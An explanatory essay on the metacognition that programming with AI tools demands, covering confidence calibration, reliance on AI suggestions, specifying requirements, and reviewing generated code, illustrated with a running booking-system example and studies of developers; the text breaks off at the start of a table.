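# Metacognitive demands of programming with AI, and the tool designs that support developers

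## What is metacognition, and why does writing code with AI call on it?

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. A student uses it to decide that they have learned a chapter and can stop studying, and a programmer uses it to notice that they still don't understand a function after reading it twice. The American psychologist John Flavell named the idea in the 1970s while studying how children become aware of their own memory and thinking. Psychologists have since measured it mostly with tests of memory, reasoning and perception.

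Programming with AI gives software developers a particular reason to care about metacognition. Developers who write a function by hand work out what it should do partly while writing it, and they usually end up knowing why each line is there. When they use an AI tool instead, they have to say what they want before any code exists, then judge code they did not write. Developers have always written specifications and reviewed each other's work, but these tasks now take up more of the day. Both depend on developers' sense of what they know and want, which can be badly wrong.

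### Monitoring and control

Suppose a developer, Ana, maintains a booking system for meeting rooms. She needs a function that checks whether two bookings clash, and an AI tool writes one in four lines. The code looks fine, but whether it is correct depends on how it compares the end of one booking with the start of the next. If it uses "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", it will treat a meeting that ends at 10:00 and another that starts at 10:00 as a clash, and nobody will be able to make back-to-back bookings for a room.

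Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking of this kind into two levels. At the object level, Ana reads the lines, recalls what the comparison operator does and works through a case or two. The meta level holds a model of how that work is going, such as "the first condition makes sense, but what about back-to-back meetings?" Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, as when Ana notices that she is unsure. Control carries information back down, as when she rereads the comparison or runs the function on a meeting that ends at 10:00 and another that starts then. Control can start, continue or end an action, but it brings back no information by itself, so a person who had control without monitoring would act without knowing how the work was going.

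Noticing a doubt and acting on it can fail separately. Ana may notice her doubt and merge the code anyway because it is late on a Friday. Or she may never feel a doubt, and so have no reason to look again. A tool that reminds developers to follow up on their doubts would not help her in the second case.

Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds as imperfect measurements whose errors researchers can study. People act on these judgments whether or not they are accurate. In a 1988 experiment by Nelson and a colleague, college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49% of the items. According to the model, learners stop studying once their sense of mastery reaches the standard they have set, so if that sense is inflated, they stop too soon. The 49% comes from a memory test with one study session per item, and there is no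 reason to expect the same figure for code, but the stopping rule plausibly carries over. Ana stops reading when the function feels clear to her, which may be well before she understands it.

### Knowledge, feelings and abilities

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024) adapted this model to people who work with AI, and its terms help describe what Ana does.

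Metacognitive knowledge is what she explicitly believes about her own mind, such as that she tends to make mistakes on boundary cases. A metacognitive experience is something she feels while working, such as a hesitation at the comparison sign, and she may hardly be aware of it. The two influence each other. Enough hesitations over dates and times can lead her to believe she is bad at them, and that belief can come to mind the next time she hesitates. Feelings can also mislead. The best-known example is processing fluency, the feeling that a mental task is easy, which can produce what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* calls an "illusion of correctness".

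Within monitoring, Tankelevitch and colleagues single out self-awareness and confidence. Self-awareness includes knowing what one is trying to achieve. If Ana has not decided whether back-to-back meetings should count as a clash, she cannot ask for the right function or recognise it when she sees it. Confidence is her estimate of how well she can do something or has done it. In this case, it is how likely she thinks she is to have read the function correctly.

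On the control side, Tankelevitch and colleagues identify flexibility and task decomposition. Flexibility means changing approach when the current one isn't working, as when Ana gives up on rereading and tries the function on ten pairs of bookings. Decomposition means splitting a job into parts that one can act on. For example, "stop double bookings" becomes a clash check, a rule for cancelled meetings and some handling of time zones. They concede that decomposition is only partly metacognitive, because much of it is ordinary thinking about the problem. This matters a lot in programming, because a developer who forgets time zones may not know that they cause trouble, and reflecting on her own thinking won't reveal it.

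Psychologists also disagree about whether metacognition is a general ability or one that people build separately in each field. If people build it separately, a developer who judges her own code well may still judge an AI's code badly.

### Demand and load

Metacognitive demand is the amount of monitoring and control a task requires, while cognitive load is the total mental effort it takes. Metacognitive demand adds to cognitive load, but much of that load has nothing to do with metacognition. Tankelevitch and colleagues give the example of typing a request, which takes more effort than speaking it but hardly any more reflection. Ana's need to decide what she thinks about back-to-back meetings raises both metacognitive demand and cognitive load.

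A tool may reduce a developer's work and still leave them a lot to supervise. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), half of the 203 developers said that coding agents lightened their workload but also found five or more kinds of supervision very or extremely demanding.

### When is confidence any good?

Suppose Ana and a colleague, Ben, look at the same 100 AI suggestions for the booking system. Seventy are correct and thirty are wrong. For each suggestion, each of them writes down how sure they are that it is correct.

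Ana writes 70% for every suggestion. Her average confidence equals the share of correct suggestions, so her calibration is perfect. But her ratings don't help her find the thirty bad ones. She has no resolution, the degree to which a person's confidence separates the cases they get right from those they get wrong (here, correct suggestions from wrong ones).

Ben gives a confidence rating of 95% to every correct suggestion and 75% to every wrong one, so his ratings separate the two groups completely. But his average rating is (70 × 95 + 30 × 75) / 100 = 89%, and only 70% of the suggestions are correct, so he is overconfident by 19 points.

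Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use a similar example to show that the two qualities are distinct. They also describe a score that combines them, the Brier score. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), squares it and averages over all the cases, so that lower is better:

- Ana: 0.7 × (0.70 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0)² = 0.21
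- Ben: 0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.75 − 0)² ≈ 0.17

Ben has the better score despite his overconfidence. The score is the unpredictability of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution. For Ana that is 0.21 + 0 − 0, and for Ben 0.21 + 0.17 − 0.21. The penalty is calculated separately at each level of confidence, and Ben's is so large because the suggestions he rated at 75% were never correct.

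Which quality matters more depends on the decision. Ana knows about thirty of the suggestions are bad, so she knows the batch needs thorough testing and can sensibly ask whether the tool is worth using. Ben thinks only about eleven are bad and may not bother. But if they have time to inspect just thirty suggestions, Ben will pick the right thirty, while Ana will do no better than choosing at random.

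Researchers can measure resolution in several ways, all of which need a confidence rating for each item. The simplest, which *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls discrimination, is average confidence when correct minus average confidence when incorrect, which is 20 points for Ben and 0 for Ana. Asking developers once how good they are at spotting bad AI code yields a single gap between belief and performance. Fleming and Lau point out that such a gap can reflect either general overconfidence or a real inability to tell right from wrong. They add that people tend to show better resolution on easier tasks, so it is hard to compare groups whose tasks differed in difficulty.

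### From confidence to reliance

Confidence does no harm until somebody acts on it. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong, which leaves room for two kinds of error, each with its own rate:

- overreliance rate = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions
- underreliance rate = correct suggestions rejected / all correct suggestions

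Say that Ana and Ben each accept any suggestion whose rating reaches some bar.

| Developer and bar | Accepts | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 60% | all 100 | 30/30 = 100% | 0/70 = 0% |
| Ana, 80% | none | 0/30 = 0% | 70/70 = 100% |
| Ben, 60% | all 100 | 30/30 = 100% | 0/70 = 0% |
| Ben, 80% | the 70 correct ones | 0/30 = 0% | 0/70 = 0% |

No confidence threshold helps Ana, because changing it only trades one kind of error for the other. Ben can avoid every error, but only with a threshold above 75% and no higher than 95%. If he follows the reasonable-sounding rule of accepting whatever he thinks is more likely right than wrong, he accepts everything because he is overconfident.

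Most people will fall somewhere in between. A developer who accepts 63 of the 70 correct suggestions and 12 of the 30 wrong ones has an overreliance rate of 40% (12/30) and an underreliance rate of 10% (7/70). Only 16% of the 75 suggestions she accepted are wrong, which sounds much milder than 40% but describes the same behaviour.

Judging whether a design has helped requires measuring both underreliance and overreliance. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right on 75% of trials. Between two of the conditions, underreliance fell, as the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%. But overreliance rose, as the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People were following the AI more without getting better at telling when to follow it, and the overall share of right decisions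 rose from roughly 62% to 67% because most of the advice was good.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that simple accept-or-reject rates don't show whether the person would have been right alone. If Ana would have written the same four lines herself, accepting them may show only that she agreed with the AI. To address this, 20 of the 22 studies asked people for a decision before showing them the advice. That is hard to do with code, because a developer who has already written the function has little use for the tool. Twenty of the 22 studies relied on novices, so their results may not apply to professionals.

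*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes much of this research as treating reliance as a yes-or-no choice about all or part of an output. But developers often keep a suggestion and fix it, and a function can be correct for every booking except those that touch. Any study of code has to decide how to count such cases, and that decision can change both rates.

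### Completion, chat and agents

What a developer has to monitor depends a good deal on the tool.

Code completion suggests code inside the editor as the developer types. GitHub Copilot, in its original form, is the best-known example. When Ana types the name of her function, the four lines appear in grey, and she can accept them with a keystroke. She doesn't have to write a request, but she does have to work out what the suggested code is meant to do, often while she is in the middle of her own thought.

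A chat assistant such as ChatGPT answers written requests with code or explanations, and the developer decides what to use. Ana has to write out what she wants, including details she would never have needed to spell out for herself, but she can ask follow-up questions.

A coding agent works towards a goal over many steps with little or no input. Ana might write "stop people double-booking rooms" and come back to find that the agent has planned the change, edited six files and run the tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes the move to agents as both a gain in capability and a redistribution of work between developers and AI. Going by the categories in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Ana's share is to plan the task, review the result, redirect the agent when it goes wrong, fix some things by hand, and maintain the instructions and tests that guide later runs.

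Some products offer more than one of these modes, so a finding about "Copilot" may concern completion or something quite different.

### The developer as manager

Tankelevitch and colleagues compare the user of generative AI to a manager who delegates to a team. A manager has to know what she wants, break it into tasks she can explain, judge the results with the right degree of confidence, and change the plan when it isn't working. Before any of that, she has to decide whether to delegate.

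The comparison with managing people holds only up to a point. People mostly make mistakes that others can anticipate, and a manager gets to know her staff, but generative models can make subtle errors that no human would make and may answer the same request differently each time. Experience with people can even be a hindrance. In one study that Tankelevitch and colleagues discuss, participants improving a chatbot expected it to have human abilities and preferred polite instructions to effective ones.

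In the framework, programming with AI demands metacognition at three points. The first is prompting, when Ana has to become aware of her goals and express them as tasks. If the result is poor, she also has to work out whether her request was vague, the model is weak at this sort of problem, or she was unlucky, since each calls for a different response.

To evaluate the AI's output, a developer needs well-calibrated confidence in her ability to judge it, which is separate from her confidence in the tool. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite an experiment on AI advice in chess in which players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on the AI, but their confidence in the AI did not.

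Programming with AI also requires an automation strategy, which is a person's decisions about which tasks to give to AI and how. To judge whether she should have used AI for a four-line function, Ana has to compare how well she would do by hand with how well she would do with the tool, including checking its output. She also has to be willing to change her habits, like the Copilot user who switched off automatic suggestions and requested them only for repetitive code or when short of ideas.

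Tankelevitch and colleagues propose strengthening the user's metacognition and reducing the demand on it. Tools can strengthen metacognition with features that support planning, self-evaluation and the management of time and workflow. For example, a tool could ask Ana what should happen when two meetings touch before it writes any code. Tools can reduce the demand with better explanations and well-chosen settings, for example by highlighting the lines where the model's confidence is lowest. They acknowledge that these two approaches overlap. Both can also add to the demand, because a question that makes Ana think adds to her load, and each new setting gives her one more thing to consider. In one study they cite of an AI coding assistant, half of the participants never changed the model's settings, even though many of them produced insecure code.

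The framework is a theoretical synthesis, and Tankelevitch and colleagues ran no experiment to test it. They noted in 2024 that nobody had yet measured and manipulated users' self-confidence with generative AI in the way researchers had with older systems. Their programming evidence comes largely from user studies of Copilot and similar tools, before today's coding agents. The framework also risks explaining too much, because almost any bad outcome can be called a metacognitive failure after the event. When the chatbot participants kept avoiding effective prompts that an interviewer had just demonstrated, Tankelevitch and colleagues read this partly as a lack of metacognitive flexibility, but habit or disbelief would fit as well. A harder test is whether developers' confidence predicts which code they accept, and whether a tool that improves their judgement of themselves also improves the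 code they accept. Later sections test the framework this way against studies of students and professionals.

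## What must a developer work out before the AI writes any code?

Much of programming happens before anyone types code. Blackwell's *First Steps in Programming* (2002) lists five things people do whenever they program, even when setting a video recorder. They decide what result they want (requirements), allow for the different circumstances the program will run in (specification), choose technical features that could produce the result (design), enter the commands (coding) and deal with anything that goes wrong (debugging). An AI tool can take over the coding and as much of the design as a developer lets it, but it can only guess at requirements nobody has told it or written down.

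Blackwell also explained why these early steps are hard. Ana sees the effect at once when she drags a meeting to a new slot on her screen. But to program a clash check, she has to describe what should happen to bookings that nobody has made yet, so she has to imagine the awkward cases.

### Goals and unstated requirements

People often start without a clear goal. In a chatbot study that Tankelevitch and colleagues discuss, participants struggled to begin, apparently because they hadn't decided what they wanted the chatbot to do. In another study, manufacturing designers found it hard to think a design through before asking an AI for it.

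Writing code by hand forces some of these decisions. Ana may not think about back-to-back meetings until she has to type the comparison sign, but she can write "check whether two bookings clash" in English without considering them.

Even a routine request leaves out many details. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education*, give the example of a student who asks for a Python function to sort numbers. The student hasn't said whether the numbers will be integers, decimals or text, whether the function should return a new list or change the old one, or whether the order should be ascending or descending. Experienced programmers settle such questions by habit and may not notice that they are making decisions.

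Chat assistants require developers to work out more in advance than code completion does. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study in which writers found it much harder to give the system explicit instructions than to let it work from their text, because they had to shift their attention from the text to the system. Explicit instructions also gave them more control.

### Splitting the task

Once Ana knows what she wants, she has to divide it into pieces the tool can handle. The best-known observations of how programmers do this come from Copilot's early days. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from academia, talk through their work on 20- to 40-minute tasks in Python, Rust, Haskell or Java.

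In one study of Copilot, programmers moved between two modes. In acceleration mode, they knew what to write next and used Copilot to write it faster. In exploration mode, they weren't sure how to proceed and used its suggestions to find an approach or an unfamiliar library function. Programmers in acceleration mode disliked long suggestions because they had to stop and read them, and three participants had turned Copilot off before the study because it distracted them. In exploration mode, programmers willingly described what they wanted in a comment, reworded it and looked through up to ten suggestions.

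Programmers mostly reached acceleration mode by splitting the problem into "microtasks", small jobs they understood well. Knowing how to solve the problem seemed to matter more than knowing the language. One participant who wasn't comfortable in Python still broke the task down and accelerated through the parts. Another, who made the least progress on the same task, said afterwards that they should have given Copilot smaller pieces and done the rest themselves.

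People who can split a task usually understand it better too, so we can't tell from these observations how much the splitting itself helped. The observations also concern a completion tool built on Codex, a 2021 model that solved 30–70% of new Python problems. The right size for each piece of a task has surely grown since then.

### How much detail is enough?

A language model will return plausible code for a one-line request as readily as for step-by-step instructions, whereas a compiler rejects a vague program. Users therefore can't easily tell what the model is capable of or how much they need to spell out. Sarkar and colleagues named this difficulty "fuzzy abstraction matching", a term Tankelevitch and colleagues also use.

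Ana could ask for her feature in at least three ways:

| Ana's request | Decisions left to the model |
|---|---|
| "Stop people double-booking rooms." | Whether touching meetings clash; whether cancelled meetings count; whether to block the booking or only warn; what to do about clashes already in the system; time zones; where in the code to put the check |
| "Before saving a booking, reject it if it overlaps another one for the same room. Touching meetings are fine. Ignore cancelled ones." | Existing clashes; time zones; the error message; where to put the check |
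| "Write a function that takes two active bookings with times in UTC. Return true if the rooms match, A starts before B ends, and B starts before A ends." | Names and coding style |

The third request is the most precise, but it takes about as long to write as the function itself. It also covers less of the feature, since Ana still has to connect the function to the rest of the system.

None of the three requests mentions what happens when two people book the same room at the same instant. Both bookings can pass the check before the system saves either. The first request leaves the model free to prevent this with a database rule, and a good model might. A detailed request passes on the developer's oversights as well as her decisions, so a model that follows the third request exactly will write the function Ana described and still allow double bookings.

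### When the result is poor

Suppose the code comes back and it is wrong. Ana has at least four explanations to choose from:

- Her request was unclear. She wrote "overlap" and never said whether touching meetings count.
- The model lacked context. It didn't see the file that shows how the system marks a cancelled booking.
- The model is weak at this kind of problem, such as time zones.
- She was unlucky, and the same request might have worked a minute later.

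All four can produce the same faulty function. Ana's obvious next step is to reword the request and try again, but the model's output can vary even when the wording doesn't, so she can't learn much about the wording from one success. Suppose the original request works 60% of the time, and she thinks it equally likely that her rewording raised this to 90% or did nothing. If the new version works once, her belief that the rewording helped should rise only from 50% to 60%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Five successes out of five would raise it to about 88%, but she has little reason to repeat a request that has just worked.

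With so little evidence, people fall back on what they already believe. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people after a programming task. Some blamed themselves when something went wrong. One said, "If the output is wrong, I must've messed up the prompt." Another spent three minutes checking whether their laptop was broken. A developer who thinks this way may keep rewording a request when the real problem is a missing file. The people working on the chatbot instead drew firm conclusions about what worked from only a handful of attempts.

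### Is it worth asking at all?

Ana also needs an automation strategy, a choice usually described with Blackwell's Attention Investment model. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (2023) explains that, in this model, programmers weigh the attention that automation would save against the attention it takes to set up, allowing for the risk that it won't work.

In a simplified version for AI tools, let M be the effort of doing the job by hand, C the effort of writing the request and checking the result, and p the chance that the result is usable. If it isn't usable, Ana notices and does the job by hand. Her expected effort with AI is C + (1 − p)M, which is less than M whenever C < pM.

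Suppose a function would take a developer ten minutes to write by hand, while asking the AI and checking its code would take six. If the AI has a 70% chance of success and she writes the function herself when it fails, she saves a minute on average (6 + 0.3 × 10 = 9). At 50%, she loses a minute. She has to guess all of these numbers before she sees any code, and the calculation leaves out wrong code that she fails to notice. Her guess at how long the function would take by hand also depends on how capable she feels. Tankelevitch and colleagues report that less self-confident people hand more work to external aids, even after researchers account for their performance.

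The model fits a script, which saves effort every time it runs, better than a four-line function, which saves effort only once. *Will Code Remain* asks what happens to the model when automation takes almost no effort. Typing the request may take almost none, but in the version above, C also includes deciding what to ask for and checking the answer. In one survey that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite, 38% of programmers said the time needed to debug or modify generated code was a very important reason for avoiding such tools. Weighing up the options also takes attention, and may not be worthwhile for very small jobs.

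### Code first, design later

So far, Ana has planned before asking the AI. Some developers may now ask first and plan afterwards. Wu and colleagues recorded 76 people, mostly recruited through university courses, on a 25-minute task in Python or Java. Sixty-two used whatever AI tools they liked, and the other 14, who had little or no experience of programming with AI, worked without it. Everyone then watched their own recording and labelled what they had been trying to do at each stage.

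Wu and colleagues searched the AI users' labels for common sequences. One was understanding the context, then implementing code, then designing or planning new code. They interpret this as developers reversing the traditional order by first getting some code from the AI and then working out the design from it.

The evidence for a reversal is weak. Wu and colleagues counted any sequence that at least 10% of participants, or seven people, followed, and they don't report how many followed this one. They didn't run the same search on the people working without AI, who may have done the same thing. The tasks also came in three or four parts, so anyone who finished one part and then planned the next would have produced this sequence. Still, some of Barke and colleagues' participants had complained years earlier that Copilot pushed them into writing code before they had settled on an overall design.

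Starting with code can show developers what they failed to ask for. One of those Copilot users saw a check in a suggestion and realised they would probably have forgotten that case. But generated code can also commit developers to an idea too early. Barke and colleagues noticed people studying the first suggestion closely and skimming the others because they assumed the best came first.

Students, too, seem to do little of their planning with the AI. Ma and colleagues gave 248 students in an introductory Python course in Japan optional access to a GPT-based assistant between 2023 and 2025. They logged 10,632 exchanges and classified a sample of 2,782. Planning requests covered concepts, the meaning of the problem and how to write the code. Requests about error messages, corrections or whether the code was right counted as monitoring, regardless of what the student was thinking. Evaluation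 requests asked for explanations or improvements.

Ma and colleagues found that students' monitoring requests to the AI far outnumbered their planning requests, and that evaluation requests were the rarest. Many sessions began with monitoring, which suggests that students turned to the AI once something had broken. But they may have planned in their heads or with a classmate, and the exercises already told them what to build. The researchers also counted "write this for me" as planning, though it may be a way to avoid planning. About 35% of the replies to planning requests contained the exact solution.

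### What developers keep for themselves

The Attention Investment model explains delegation in terms of effort, but developers have other reasons to keep work for themselves. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. They analysed 1,535 answers about particular tasks from 448 developers. For each answer, they identified the most autonomy the developer would accept on a five-level scale: no AI, suggestions only, AI work that takes effect once the developer approves it, AI decisions that the developer can veto, and full automation.

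In 74% of the answers, developers accepted, at most, AI work that needed their approval. In another 10% they accepted AI decisions that they could veto, and in 16% they accepted full automation. For system design, requirements and project planning, the median answer was that the AI should only make suggestions. The odds of accepting more autonomy in these tasks were 0.42 times the odds for development work such as coding and bug fixing. Compared with development work, the odds were 0.33 times as high for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication, and 1.67 times as high for testing, code review and security. One developer wrote that misalignment in planning "can derail entire projects". The work that developers most want to keep therefore includes much of what has to happen before the AI writes any code.

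Effort explains only part of this. Developers were more willing to give up their right of approval on mentally demanding tasks, as the attention model would predict. But those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, and those who identified with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions. Answers also varied a great deal from person to person. The type of task and the attitudes and experience that Choudhuri and colleagues measured explained about 7% of the variation, and including differences between individuals in their model raised this to 49%.

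These are stated preferences from one company that encourages AI use, and people may delegate differently under a deadline. The 74% may also be a few points too high, because Choudhuri and colleagues assigned ambiguous answers, about 8% of the total, to the lower of two levels.

### Do stronger models need less precise requests?

More capable models probably need less careful wording. When a model often misinterprets instructions, developers have to learn which phrasings work, but that knowledge becomes less useful as models improve. However capable a model is, though, it still has to be given or find facts such as whether Ana's company allows back-to-back meetings.

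Ma and colleagues found slight evidence of this. They judged 94.1% of the replies to monitoring requests correct but only 89.3% helpful. Some correct replies were unhelpful because the student had left out necessary details, and others because they used methods the course hadn't covered. Better code generation alone would not have fixed either problem.

Stronger models can still do some of the specifying. A model that can search the booking system might find hundreds of back-to-back meetings and infer that they are allowed, or ask whether they are. But developers now hand over larger jobs. "Stop people double-booking rooms" leaves many more decisions open than a request for one function, and a coding agent may make all of them before Ana sees any code. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, one of the developers most willing to delegate thought implementation shouldn't need much oversight,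 provided that "the human can correctly word out what needs to be done".

The demand on developers seems to have shifted from phrasing requests towards specifying requirements. This is an inference, because none of these studies gave the same requests to older and newer models. A direct test would do that with requests like Ana's three, and count how many failures came from misread instructions and how many from unstated requirements.

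## What does it take to judge code that one did not write?

However well Ana specifies a feature, she still has to decide whether to keep the code the AI writes. Suppose she asks for a page where staff can change their display name and phone number, and the AI returns 80 lines. She runs the code, changes her own name, and it works. But the code uses a user number sent by the browser with the form to select which profile to change. It never checks that this number matches the logged-in account, so anyone who knows how to alter the number can edit a colleague's profile.

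To catch this, Ana has to do about five things, though in practice she will go back and forth between them:

1. Reconstruct the intent. She has to recall everything she wanted, including what she never wrote down, such as that people may edit only their own profile. She also has to work out what each part of the code is for.
2. Build a model of what the code does. She follows a request from the form to the database until she can predict what will happen with inputs she hasn't tried.
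3. Look for errors, which are places where her model and her intent disagree.
4. Judge her own competence to find them. If she finds nothing wrong, the code may be sound, or she may not know what a missing permission check looks like.
5. Decide whether to stop or to check further.

Most of this is ordinary thinking about code. But judging her own competence is monitoring, and deciding whether to go on is control.

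### Unfamiliar mistakes

In an early eye-tracking study, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people from a university community, most of them students, three small Java projects containing code by GitHub Copilot. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make 12 mistakes, and participants had 20 minutes per project to find and repair them.

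Participants kept looking back and forth between the code and the comments that had prompted Copilot. Tang and colleagues suspect the participants were looking for mismatches. Eleven said they read all the code first to understand what it did overall. Participants ran the program about three times as often as they used the debugger, a tool for stepping through code line by line.

Some of Copilot's mistakes baffled participants. In a path-finding exercise, it had written the sample answers into the code, and one participant searched the numbers for a meaning. In a zoo program, it gave a lion feathers. Programmers learn from experience which mistakes people tend to make, but that experience is a poor guide to mistakes no person would make. Participants also could not ask Copilot why it had written the code that way. Its unfamiliar approach sometimes helped, though. One participant said that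 in their own code they "would fall into the same traps", whereas Copilot approached the problem differently.

Tang and colleagues told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 they didn't tell, 11 never realised. Those who knew fixed 58% of the mistakes on average, against 45% for the others, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) in a small sample. They also reported a heavier workload. Even the people who knew, whose only task was to look for mistakes, left about four in ten unfixed.

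Today's models are unlikely to make a mistake as obvious as putting feathers on a lion. Their mistakes are subtler, like the missing permission check in Ana's code, and appear in much longer stretches of code.

### More code than anyone can read

AI tools also produce code faster than people can judge it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed record of how programmers spend their time with such a tool, in this case Copilot as it was in August 2022. Twenty-one programmers at a large organisation, 11 of whom had never used Copilot before, worked on a short coding task, then watched a recording of their session and labelled each stretch with one of 12 activities.

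In one study, programmers using Copilot spent an average of 22.4% of the session thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new functionality took only 14%. Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so we can't tell whether this checking took more time than the suggestions saved. Copilot also offered only a few lines at a time, and there is little reason to expect the same figure for a chat assistant or an agent.

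The programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and put off checking it. Some wanted to see it with the editor's colour coding, and others wanted to see what Copilot would suggest next, since one suggested line might call a function that Copilot hadn't yet suggested. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, but only 18% of those they had checked before accepting. Putting off the check may not have caused the extra editing, because programmers may have been more likely to put it off when a suggestion looked unfinished. Still, because they did much of their judging after accepting, a tool that counts acceptances as approvals will overstate how many suggestions its users approve of.

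### Code that reads easily

In Tang and colleagues' study, 11 of the 28 participants praised the style or readability of generated code, and some thought it better than human code in this respect. That could be a problem because people tend to process information less when it is easy to take in. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe research showing that people use processing fluency, the felt ease of a mental task, to decide how hard to think, usually without noticing.

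In the best-known experiment on how ease of reading affects reasoning, people did better on problems in a hard-to-read font, supposedly because the difficulty made them think more carefully. But in 2015 Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. Other evidence supports the idea that ease makes people less careful, but making text harder to read doesn't seem to be a reliable way to make them more careful.

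The psychologist Rakefet Ackerman argued in 2014 that people stop working on a problem when they reach a standard of confidence, as in Nelson and Narens's model, but that this standard falls as time passes. In her experiments, people grew more confident as they worked on a problem, yet they were least confident in the answers that had taken them longest. With a fixed standard, they would have kept working until they were as sure of those answers as of the rest. They settled for less confidence when they had little to gain or were short of time.

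This evidence all comes from outside programming, mostly from puzzles and memory tasks. If it carries over, Ana might begin a review wanting to be 95% sure and settle for 75% after 40 minutes, so she would hold the most difficult code to the lowest standard. A scientist quoted in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) describes something similar. The longer and more complicated the job became, the scientist said, "the less I read it", and the more they just ran the code to see what happened.

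Tidy code may mislead developers more when an AI tool wrote it than when a person did. A colleague who names variables carelessly may also be careless about logic, so messy code is a useful warning. An AI tool, however, can make a serious error in perfectly formatted code with a helpful comment above it. To test whether tidiness misleads developers, researchers could give them the same faulty function in tidy and untidy versions and compare how often they accept each.

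### When does another check pay?

Lowering one's standard isn't always a mistake, since checking costs time too. A simple rule, offered here as an illustration, compares what a further check might save with what it costs. Let p be the chance that the code still contains an error, d the chance that the check would catch it, L the cost of missing it, and c the cost of the check. The check pays when

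p × d × L > c

Here are two cases with invented numbers, counting all costs in working time.

| | Boilerplate for a settings page | Login code |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the check catches it (d) | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of missing it (L) | 20 minutes | 40 hours |
| Expected saving (p × d × L) | 30 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Cost of the check (c) | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
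| Worth doing? | No | Yes |

The two pieces of code are equally likely to be wrong, but a mistake in the login code would do much more harm. Ana should therefore check the login code rather than the boilerplate (standard code that varies little between projects).

If her check finds nothing, the chance of a remaining error falls to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd), which is about 2.6% for the login code. A second check that is just as good would save about 31 minutes on average, so it is still worth doing. If that check also finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.3%. A third check would save less than 16 minutes, which is not worth the time it takes.

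This assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the error, and rereading often doesn't. If Ana misunderstood a line the first time, she will probably misunderstand it again. If a second reading has only a 10% chance of catching the error, it saves about 6 minutes on average and isn't worth spending 20 on. Logging in as one person and trying to change another person's profile may well be worth 20 minutes.

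Ana has to guess most of these numbers, including how good she is at finding errors. Say she believes her reading catches 90% of them when it catches half. After one clean reading, she will put the chance of a remaining error at about 0.5% instead of 2.6%, and a second check will no longer seem worthwhile. Fluent code could distort her guesses by making errors seem unlikely and her reading seem thorough.

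### What developers accept as evidence

In three studies from 2026, developers' checks range from running the code once to reasoning through every critical case.

O'Brien and colleagues analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code, nearly all of them in the United States. Each researcher described one recent task and how they had decided that the AI's output was acceptable. Most used ChatGPT. Of the researchers, 53% said they had run the code, 23% that they had inspected its output and 19% that they had read the code. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2.0% mentioned asking a colleague or supervisor. Scientists often write code to find out something they don't know, so they may have no right answer to compare the output with.

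The researchers also rated how confident they were in evaluating the output. Their confidence was not reliably linked to which checks they reported or how many. It was higher among those with more confidence in the tool (r = 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (r = 0.30). Their confidence seems to have come from something other than checking. But the accounts were short, and people may have left out checks they took for granted. Some tasks also need only a quick look, such as making the lines on a graph thicker. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't see whether anyone's code was right, so they can't say who was overconfident.

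Professional engineers, too, can be satisfied once the code works. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), 15 software engineers with one to five years' experience discussed security in an interview, and 14 of them then did a coding task with Gemini CLI, a command-line AI tool. The task instructions didn't mention security. At least 12 of the 14 left it out of their first prompt (the paper also says that all 14 did), although they had just discussed it.

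Only two engineers caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out. One spotted the flaw in Ana's code, where a profile page trusted the user number in the request. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack he hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had security holes. One said he wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result at work, so the low stakes probably explain part of this. Bappy and colleagues also had no comparison group writing code by hand, and developers overlooked security long before they had AI tools.

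They report that engineers placed similar trust in boilerplate and in security-critical code. Under the stopping rule, similar trust is reasonable if errors are equally common in both, but security-critical code still warrants more checking because a missed error there does much more harm.

Reviewers of other people's work describe a much higher standard. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that others usually review before merging. Each person answered matching questions about requests from human developers and requests that came mainly from AI.

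| Rahman and colleagues' respondents | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
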